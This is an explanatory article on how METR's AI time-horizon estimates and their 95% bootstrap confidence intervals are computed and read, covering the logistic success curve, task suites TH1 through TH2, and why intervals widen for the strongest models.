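# Confidence intervals on AI time-horizon estimates: how they are reported and how to read them

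## What is a time horizon, and what is the range printed beside it?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a given probability. In late 2025, METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

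The point estimate, 4 hours 49 minutes, is the single value that best fits the test results. It means METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The other two figures are the ends of a range, which shows how far the estimate might have moved if METR had picked other tasks of the same general kind. The range runs from just under two hours to two and a half working days of a skilled person's time, so the upper end is about eleven times the lower.

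### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to replace the usual percentage score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). A percentage score shows little about what a model could do at work, and it stops being useful once models solve nearly all the problems. The new method puts tasks that take anywhere from a few seconds to many hours on one scale, the time a person needs to complete them.

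The test set contains 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at 3 seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 9-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An 8-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run 30 times as fast. Software scores the results.

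METR has revised this task suite twice since the original, TH1, came out in March 2025. TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks. TH2 followed in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented METR's newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The version matters when quoting a number. The 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 is a TH1 figure. METR's release post for TH1.1 (2026) put the same model at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

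Each task has a human time. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. A geometric mean multiplies n times together and takes the nth root, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), puts the share of TH1.1 tasks with such estimates at 29%.

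The people being timed start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so they take longer than an insider might expect. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR rates at five hours may take someone who already knows the project an hour or less.

### The success curve

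The model then attempts every task several times, using a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and passes results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, while METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

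This leaves two numbers for each task, its human time and the model's success rate on it. Success tends to fall as human time grows, and METR describes the fall with an S-shaped logistic curve, one for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the predicted chance that the model completes it. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the curve match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β.

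The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks each. In the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families.

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success level p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.5 the bracket is 1 and the result is h. For p = 0.8 the result is h(1/4)^(1/β). A research note by Alexander Barry for METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. With h = 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6 (using natural logarithms), (1/4)^(1/0.6) is roughly 0.1, and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The same curve declines gently, predicting success on 95% of attempts at 6-minute tasks, 82% at one hour, 66% at four hours and 40% at 24 hours. If the slope were 1.2, the 50% horizon would be the same but the 80% horizon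 would be 3 hours 47 minutes, so any error in the slope produces an error in the 80% figure.

Slopes from different sources are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, which gives the curve just described a slope of 0.42. The choice of base doesn't change the horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also define what METR's curve estimates. They treat the suite as a sample from a large population of tasks. The true success curve gives the model's average chance of success over all tasks in that population with a given human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which this average is 50%. A horizon therefore depends on the population of tasks as well as the model. For example, Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight than on software tasks.

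### Two common misreadings

The hours in "a 5-hour horizon" measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can run by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long series of small jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which it considers a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could share them out. In tasks that belong at the long end, each step depends on what came before, such as hunting a bug through a complex system where every fix exposes another fault.

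The "50%" is also misleading, because a model's success rate on individual tasks near the horizon is often far from 50%. METR has published a breakdown for GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose time horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had even odds, six attempts per task would produce all passes or all failures on only about 3% of tasks.

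So the 50% is mostly an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot, with a smaller contribution from chance. Trying again therefore often won't help, and a user can't tell from the horizon alone which group a particular job falls into. Kwa adds that people can't necessarily hand over all tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

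### What the 95% interval means

The estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include, and the interval shows how much. To calculate it, METR redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the existing data, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Opus 4.5, 2.5% of the redraws gave a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes and 2.5% gave one above 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

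If METR repeated its measurement many times, drawing a new set of tasks from the same population and computing a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true horizon, provided the assumptions behind the fit hold. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the one interval METR printed contains the true horizon. Still, it does little harm to read the interval as the range of horizons reasonably consistent with the results, with values near the ends less well supported than those in the middle.

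The move from TH1 to TH1.1 gave a rough check on the intervals. METR's release post lists old and new estimates for seven models, and for six of them the new point estimate fell inside the old interval. The exception was a late-2023 version of GPT-4, whose estimate dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. The test is mild because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them revised, while the intervals describe the variation expected from a draw of entirely new tasks.

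Several things that a reader might take the interval to mean, it does not mean:

- It is not the span of task lengths that the model can handle. Opus 4.5 will fail some tasks far shorter than 1 hour 49 minutes.
- It is not the scatter to expect from running the same model on the same suite again. That scatter is smaller, because the tasks stay put.
- It does not cover every source of error. METR's fit treats each human time as exactly known, for instance. When a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%.
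- It has no bearing on other kinds of work. An interval from software tasks carries no information about how the model would do at, say, negotiating a contract.

The exact minutes at either end of the range also matter little, so readers can round it to roughly 2 to 20 hours. For the same TH1 point estimate of 289 minutes, METR has at different times printed upper ends of 20 hours 25 minutes, 21 hours 8 minutes and 21 hours 25 minutes, presumably because each round of random redraws gives a slightly different result.

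### Why to read horizons in multiples

The TH1 interval for Opus 4.5 extends 3 hours below the point estimate and more than 15 hours above it. It is less lopsided in multiples, since the lower end is the point estimate divided by 2.7 and the upper end is the point estimate multiplied by 4.2. Multiples are the natural way to read these numbers because the fit uses the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as long as the step from eight hours to sixteen.

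Another reason is the wide spread of the estimates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and Opus 4.6's is more than 20,000 times as long. On a chart with a linear scale in hours, nearly all the early models and their intervals would lie flat along the bottom.

The table gives five TH1.1 estimates in both forms. The first four are from METR's January 2026 release and predate a March correction to the fit, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

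| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | ÷ 2.2 | × 2.0 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | ÷ 1.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | ÷ 1.8 | × 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | ÷ 1.9 | × 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | ÷ 2.3 | × 5.5 |

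The intervals for GPT-4 and o3 are very different in minutes, but both extend about a factor of two either side of the estimate. The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided even when expressed in multiples, because the suite has too few very long tasks to estimate its upper end precisely.

The same multiple of human time can be a large or a small step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on the TH1.1 tasks, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Their curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Likewise, an interval from 3 to 30 minutes leaves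 less doubt about a model's ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

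## How is the interval calculated?

Statisticians call the redrawing behind METR's intervals a bootstrap. METR uses it because building thousands of task suites and testing every model on each one isn't feasible. Its bootstrap is hierarchical, meaning that it draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. One family, for example, consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes.

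### The steps

Alexander Barry's note for METR sets out the procedure for TH1.1. For each model, METR does the following:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real suite. "With replacement" means that a family goes back into the pot after each draw, so some families come up two or three times and others never.
2. Draw tasks within each of those families in the same way.
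3. Draw attempts within each of those tasks in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights (one over the square root of family size), since the redraw has a different mix of tasks.
5. Refit the success curve and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. When the resulting horizons are sorted by size, the ends of the 95% interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, roughly the 250th value from the bottom and the 250th from the top. Because the ends are positions in a sorted list, they need not be equally far from the point estimate.

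The redraws differ substantially from the real suite. TH1.1 has 79 families, and each has about a 37% chance of being left out of any given redraw, so a typical redraw contains about 50 of them, some more than once.

Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says that reproducing its results takes about 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the intervals. He gives the computing time as one reason for keeping a simple two-parameter curve.

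### A toy example

Suppose a suite has four families with seven tasks in all, and a model attempts each task eight times.

| Family | Tasks | Human time | Successes out of 8 | Weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data conversion | 4 | 1 hour | 8, 8, 8, 6 | 1/2 |
| Bug fixing | 1 | 1 hour | 7 | 1 |
| Code speed-up | 1 | 16 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Security puzzle | 1 | 16 hours | 6 | 1 |

The weighted success rate is 92% at one hour and 50% at 16 hours. With only two human times, the fitted curve passes exactly through both points, so the 50% horizon is 16 hours.

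Now suppose a redraw picks data conversion once, bug fixing once and code speed-up twice, and leaves out the security puzzle. Within data conversion, it picks the first task twice and the third and fourth once each. It then redraws the attempts. One copy of the code speed-up task gets one success and the other gets three, while the one-hour tasks keep their old success rates. The success rate at 16 hours is now 25%, and the horizon falls to 6.7 hours.

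An equally likely redraw misses code speed-up and picks the security puzzle twice, with five successes in one copy and seven in the other. This makes the success rate at 16 hours 75%. The curve reaches 50% only well past the longest task, which puts the horizon at 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Both redraws moved the success rate on long tasks by 25 percentage points, but the first divided the horizon by 2.4 and the second multiplied it by more than 10.

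The weights matter when a large family is drawn more than once. If the data conversion family is drawn twice, the redraw contains eight of its tasks. Together they count as much as four single-task families if each keeps its old weight of one half, but as much as 2.8 if they are weighted as one family of eight.

METR's code used to skip this reweighting. Kwa and colleagues included the fix among the tasks from METR's codebase that they gave to people and models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each failed it on all five attempts.

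### Which other suites does the method imagine?

The redraws represent other suites that METR might have built in the same way. The method assumes that the families in the real suite vary as much as those in the wider population METR could have drawn from.

In his note for METR, Kwa attributes the lower end of the TH1 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 to redraws that happen to pick tasks harder for the model than their human times suggest. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, so the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are drawn.

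A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. In a note for METR, Barry removed the 34 tasks whose details are public and recalculated the horizons. For most models the 50% horizon moved by no more than 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that contributes only five tasks to the suite. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 passed between none and half. A redraw that misses those tasks will produce a similar drop. The lower figure is still inside the model's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

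Kwa concedes, though, that the distribution behind the suite is not well defined, and says METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. The task families were not drawn at random from all software work, so the interval doesn't account for any bias that would affect every suite METR might build. It also doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the choice of curve, because every redraw uses the same times and the same kind of curve.

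### Why 228 tasks count as far fewer

A model that can make a small crossword can probably make a slightly larger one, so the second result adds little to the first. A standard formula shows how much n results are worth when each pair has correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A family of 16 tasks counts as 16 independent tasks if there is no correlation between them, four if the correlation is 0.2, and one if it is perfect. METR's square-root rule counts such a family as four, which matches a fairly modest correlation for a family of that size. Nguyen and Fithian call the rule a heuristic. According to Barry, dropping it changes the horizon estimates themselves by less than 10%.

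Drawing whole families has a larger effect on the width of the interval. If METR drew single tasks from the pool of 228, nearly every redraw would contain part of every large family, and much of the variation between redraws would average out. The interval would be too narrow, by a factor of up to about 1.7 if all families were the same size and results within each family were perfectly correlated. The number of families, 79, is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also use the family as the unit when they calculate intervals for their own comparisons of curves.

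Even 79 is too high for a strong model, because the suite includes 66 very short tasks that provide little information about whether a model's horizon is 8 hours or 16. Those tasks belonged to only five families in the original paper.

### Why more attempts help so little

Eight attempts at each of 228 tasks give METR about 1,800 results per model. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. They calculate that this figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and METR's type of curve gave the true chance of success on every task.

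A likely explanation for the gap is that a model can do some tasks of a given length and not others, as with GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, while the curve gives all tasks of that length the same chance of success. Further attempts at a task therefore mostly repeat the earlier results, even though METR launches each attempt separately and one doesn't influence the next.

A rough calculation from the GPT-5 results shows how little repeated attempts at the same task add. METR found that GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task is treated as a coin flip, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is two thirds. By the formula above, six attempts at one task then give as much information as about 1.4 attempts at different tasks. Raising the number of attempts per task from six to infinity would narrow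 the interval for GPT-5's average success rate on such tasks by only about 4%, while doubling the number of tasks, with the new ones unrelated to the old, would narrow it by 29%.

The same logic applies to other tests of language models. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a guide from the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed, recommends running each test input three or five times if the budget allows. It then redraws the inputs, keeping all the runs of each input together. METR also redraws the attempts. The success rates already include the chance variation between attempts, so this extra step counts some of it twice and makes the interval slightly wider than necessary.

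### Redraws in which the curve barely falls

Some redraws have no sensible 50% horizon. In the toy suite, a redraw might pick bug fixing twice and the security puzzle twice. If the model passes 75% of attempts at both task lengths, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%. If it passes 75% at one hour and 88% at 16 hours, the fitted curve rises with task length. The horizon formula then gives less than two minutes, even though the model did well on both tasks.

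The real suite is much less prone to this, because it has dozens of tasks that take people only seconds and that strong models nearly always pass. A more realistic problem is that some redraws produce curves that fall very slowly, which puts the 50% point far beyond the longest task. These redraws make up the top of the sorted list.

The upper end of the interval depends on how the software handles such cases. Suppose that the curve never falls to 50% in 100 of 10,000 redraws. If the software counts these as infinitely long horizons, they take the top 100 places, and the 250th-highest value, which sets the upper end, is still finite. With more than 250 such redraws, the interval would have no finite upper end. Discarding them instead would lower the upper end. Taking the formula literally for rising curves would be worse, because it would move some of the model's best redraws to the bottom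 of the list.

In his description of the bootstrap, Barry gives no rule for fits that never cross 50%. Elsewhere, he added random noise to the human times and fitted a more flexible curve. Some of those fits never crossed 50%, and he left that estimate blank.

The upper end for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, but no task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours. At least 2.5% of the redraws therefore put the 50% point at more than twice the length of any task METR tested. Estimates that far beyond the tested tasks depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so it is safer to read "66 hours" as "the data don't set a firm upper limit" than as a measured boundary.

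### Does a 95% interval really cover 95%?

Percentile intervals tend to be too narrow when they are calculated from few independent units. A sample that small usually varies less than the population, and no redraw can include a kind of task that the suite lacks.

For a plain average of normally distributed results, an interval that should cover the true value 95% of the time covers it a little over 94% of the time with 79 units, about 93% with 20, 90% with 10 and 85% with 5. A horizon is more complicated than an average, and the lopsided results in the toy example suggest that its intervals could cover the true value even less often.

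The size of the shortfall therefore depends on how many families contribute. It would be negligible if all 79 contributed equally, but for the strongest models, most of the information comes from the families with long tasks. If there were only ten of those, the coverage might be nearer 90%. The double counting of chance variation has the opposite effect, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Neither Barry nor Nguyen and Fithian report a test of the coverage, which would involve generating artificial results from a known horizon many times and counting how often the interval contained it.

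### Each model gets its own redraws

METR runs the procedure separately for each model, so a redraw for Opus 4.5 may contain many tasks that are unusually easy for models while the matching redraw for GPT-5 contains many hard ones. The published intervals therefore don't measure the uncertainty in the difference between two models.

Two models' intervals don't show how much the gap between their horizons depends on the choice of tasks. If the models pass and fail exactly the same attempts, their intervals will be practically the same, and the gap will be zero on any suite drawn from those results. Two models that reach the same horizon by solving quite different tasks could also have the same intervals, but a suite with more of the tasks that one model solves could put that model far ahead.

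Real models are more like the first pair. Kwa and colleagues report that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate and a hard set lowers them all. An interval for the difference between two models' horizons would have to be calculated using the same redraws for both, and it would usually be narrower than their separate intervals suggest.

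## Why are the intervals widest for the strongest models, and have longer tasks narrowed them?

For most of the models METR has tested, the upper end of the 95% interval is about three to five times the lower end, but for the strongest models of 2026 it is six to sixteen times. The table below lists published 50% horizons with their intervals in brackets, and "Width" is the upper end divided by the lower end. The figures for models that appear on both suites come from METR's release post for TH1.1, and the corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra.

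| Model | TH1 | Width | TH1.1 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 4.1 | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min (4.0 to 16.1 min) | 4.0 | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5 min) | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94 min) | 3.4 | 60 min (32 to 106 min) | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44 to 144 min) | 3.3 | 101 min (58 to 170 min) | 2.9 |
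| o3 | 94 min (48 to 165 min) | 3.4 | 121 min (74 to 201 min) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 4.1 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 11.5 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | – | – | 14.5 h (6 to 98 h) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after the March 2026 correction | – | – | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | 12 |
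| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) | 6.5 |

An interval widens as the model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. A long horizon doesn't by itself make the interval wide. On TH1.1, o3's horizon is 35 times that of the first GPT-4, yet its interval is narrower. During 2025, TH1 began to run out of long enough tasks, and the width rose from 4.1 for GPT-5 to 5.1 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, and then to 11.5 for Opus 4.5. On TH1.1, the width for Opus 4.5 is 4.3.

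### Too few long tasks

METR puts only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 at 16 hours or more. Another 26 take between 8 and 16 hours, and the longest takes 30 hours.

This doesn't make GPT-4 hard to measure. The longest task is about 500 times its horizon, so the suite has plenty of tasks that GPT-4 nearly always fails, and these failures show clearly where its ability ends. But the longest task is only 15 times o3's horizon, 6 times that of Opus 4.5 and 2.5 times that of Opus 4.6. Most of the suite's data on Opus 4.6 comes from successes on tasks well below its horizon.

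A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from a few tasks is. Suppose a model always passes half of all tasks of a certain length and always fails the other half. Its success rate on 31 unrelated tasks of that length would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With five tasks, the margin would be about 44 points, which rules out very little.

The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the same problem at much shorter task lengths. Kwa and colleagues first put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, yet it passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. The estimate was lower than those results suggest because the model failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours. Those failures pulled the fitted curve below the success rates METR had observed between 30 minutes and two hours.

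The two-to-four-hour band contained six tasks, and the model passed none of them. Most were security puzzles, so the failures may reflect a weakness in security as much as a limit on task length. If the model had passed three of the six, its horizon would probably have been well over an hour. Only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, and the best models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. The other tasks in the suite also affect the fit, but these 14 strongly influenced where each curve crossed 50%.

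### A shallow slope magnifies small errors

The number of long tasks limits how precisely METR can measure a model's success rate on them. The slope of the success curve determines how much an error in that rate changes the horizon estimate.

A curve with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope β of 0.6 roughly describes Opus 4.6. It predicts success on 60% of attempts at 6-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks, so a fourfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by only 20 points. If METR's measured success rate near 12 hours is ten points too high or too low, the estimated horizon will therefore be off by a factor of about two.

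In general, if the slope is right and the success rate at the horizon is wrong by e (0.1 for ten points), the horizon is wrong by a factor of

((0.5 + e)/(0.5 − e))^(1/β)

With β = 0.6, an error of 5 percentage points in the success rate moves the horizon by a factor of 1.4, 10 points by 2.0 and 20 points by 4.1. With β = 1.2, the same errors move it by factors of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0. A steep curve therefore gives a fairly precise horizon even when the success rates are rough.

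The slope is so shallow because human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model. Even if a model passed every task below some level of difficulty and failed every task above it, the success curve would drop straight from 100% to 0% only if METR could sort tasks by their difficulty for models. When tasks are sorted by human time, each length includes some tasks the model passes and some it fails, and the share it passes falls only gradually as the tasks get longer.

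### Why the upper end is looser than the lower

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from the point estimate divided by 2.3 to the point estimate multiplied by 5.5, so it is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. This is because each bootstrap resample also produces its own slope. If the slope were fixed, an error in either direction would change the horizon by the same multiple, and the interval would be symmetric on that scale.

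The curve for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks and 50% on 12-hour tasks. To simplify, suppose the one-hour figure is exactly right, because the suite has many tasks of about that length, but the 12-hour figure could be off by 15 percentage points.

- If the rate at 12 hours is really 35%, the curve must fall faster to get there. The slope rises to 0.85, and the curve crosses 50% at 5.8 hours.
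- If the rate at 12 hours is really 65%, the curve falls more slowly. The slope drops to 0.35, and the curve doesn't reach 50% until 70 hours.

The same 15-point error divides the horizon by 2.1 in one direction and multiplies it by 5.8 in the other. This gives a range of 5.8 to 70 hours, close to the published 5.3 to 66 hours, although this calculation uses two points instead of every task, as the real one does.

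The lower crossing lies between one hour and 12 hours, where the suite has both shorter and longer tasks to constrain the curve. The upper crossing lies beyond the longest task METR ran. The curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in its slope moves the crossing a long way.

To constrain the upper end of the interval as tightly as the lower end, METR would need many tasks as far above the horizon as the one-hour tasks are below it. The 12-hour horizon is 12 times as long as a one-hour task, so these tasks would need to be 12 times as long as the horizon, which is 144 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. The curve predicts 18% success at that length, compared with 82% at one hour.

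The upper end of an interval can move more than the point estimate or the lower end. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, it retested several models on the TH1 tasks. The point estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes. The lower end of its interval rose by 27%, and the upper end by 77%, from just over four hours to more than seven.

### Saturation

Evaluators call a test saturated when a model solves so much of it that the results no longer set a useful upper limit on the model's ability. TH1 was bound to become saturated soon because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind METR's estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less.

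TH1.1 was then nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's data that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. It never solved the other five, and most of the evidence against a very long horizon has to come from tasks like those. Cotra wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because there are so few long tasks and partly because many of their human completion times are guesses.

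In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its web page of estimates. The same day, it added a notice beside the page's chart: ["Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."] Only five tasks in the suite are longer than 16 hours.

The estimate for Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" means that the best-fit value lies at or beyond the limit of the range where METR trusts its suite. It does not make 16 hours a guaranteed minimum, since the interval extends down to about half that. Of the three numbers, 8.5 hours has the most data behind it, and 55 hours is well inside the range labeled unreliable in the notice.

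The interval for Mythos Preview is only half as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, a weaker model, but this does not show that METR measured Mythos Preview more precisely. The bootstrap only resamples results METR already has, and it works only when those results include both successes and failures. If a model passed every attempt at every task, every resample would also consist entirely of passes. The resamples would not vary, even though the suite would place no upper limit on the model's time horizon. As a model nears that state, the width of its interval becomes a poor guide to how much METR knows.

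### What TH1.1 achieved, and what it cost

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR added 73 tasks for TH1.1. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

For Opus 4.5, the change made the interval about 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. This is roughly the expected improvement, since going from 14 to 31 unrelated tasks would by itself narrow the interval by about a third.

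METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. But the narrowing came from the new tasks, not the software. When METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, the interval was 1 hour 46 minutes to 20 hours 58 minutes, as wide as before.

Intervals for other models improved much less. The interval for o3 narrowed somewhat, while those for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed and those for both versions of GPT-4 became slightly wider. Extra eight-hour tasks add almost no information about a model with a four-minute horizon. They should have narrowed the interval for GPT-5, but its point estimate also rose by 55%, closer to the lengths at which the suite has few tasks, and this probably offset the improvement.

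As METR added long tasks, it relied more on estimates of how long they take people. In TH1, it had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more (43%). In TH1.1, it had timed people on 5 of 31 (16%) and used estimates for the rest. Because the bootstrap treats every human time as exact, adding tasks with rougher times can narrow the interval without a matching gain in accuracy.

The new suite also measures something slightly different. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a somewhat different distribution of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and worth the change, but part of the shift in estimates between TH1 and TH1.1 comes from this change in what is measured rather than from greater precision.

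The improvement soon ended for the strongest models. METR released TH1.1 in January 2026. On February 20 it added Opus 4.6, whose interval had an upper end of 98 hours and was wider than any Opus 4.5 had on TH1. Even the corrected interval for Opus 4.6 is slightly wider than Opus 4.5's on TH1.

### TH2 and the price of still longer tasks

Mythos Preview was the last model on the TH1.1 chart. METR's next update, TH2, came six months later, in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their post that these capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

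Newsroom America describes the human times for TH2's longer tasks as estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to estimating difficulty and timing people. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report from the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure has no interval, so it can't show whether the longer tasks have narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. Opus 4.5 remains the clearest case in which they did.

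If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the slope is still 0.6, tasks on which the model succeeds only 20% of the time would be ten times as long as its horizon, or 400 hours (ten working weeks). Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing one task of this length would take 40 weeks of skilled work, assuming that everyone finished. A suite would need dozens of such tasks, from unrelated families, to limit the upper end of the interval. At these lengths, METR can hardly avoid relying on estimates of how long the tasks take.

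It is also unclear how many tasks of that length exist. METR doesn't count a task as long if people could easily split it into independent pieces, and Cotra points out that human work seems to become easier to split as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can usually build different parts of a project of a month or more at the same time. If most such projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that can do the shorter tasks and keep good records might be able to complete the whole project. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of one person's working time.

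In March 2026 Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best models would have time horizons above 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure them. She suspected that METR would struggle to make new, similar tasks that could measure horizons that long.

Nguyen and Fithian also point out that, although tasks in the current range become harder for models at a roughly steady rate with each doubling of human time, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, this may not continue for longer tasks. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult for models than week-long ones, success rates would barely fall between the two lengths, and a horizon in that stretch would be uncertain however many tasks METR built. A fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal the problem. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of estimated task difficulty against human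 time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see any flat or steep stretches. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics, though diagnostics can't make the horizon in a flat stretch more certain.

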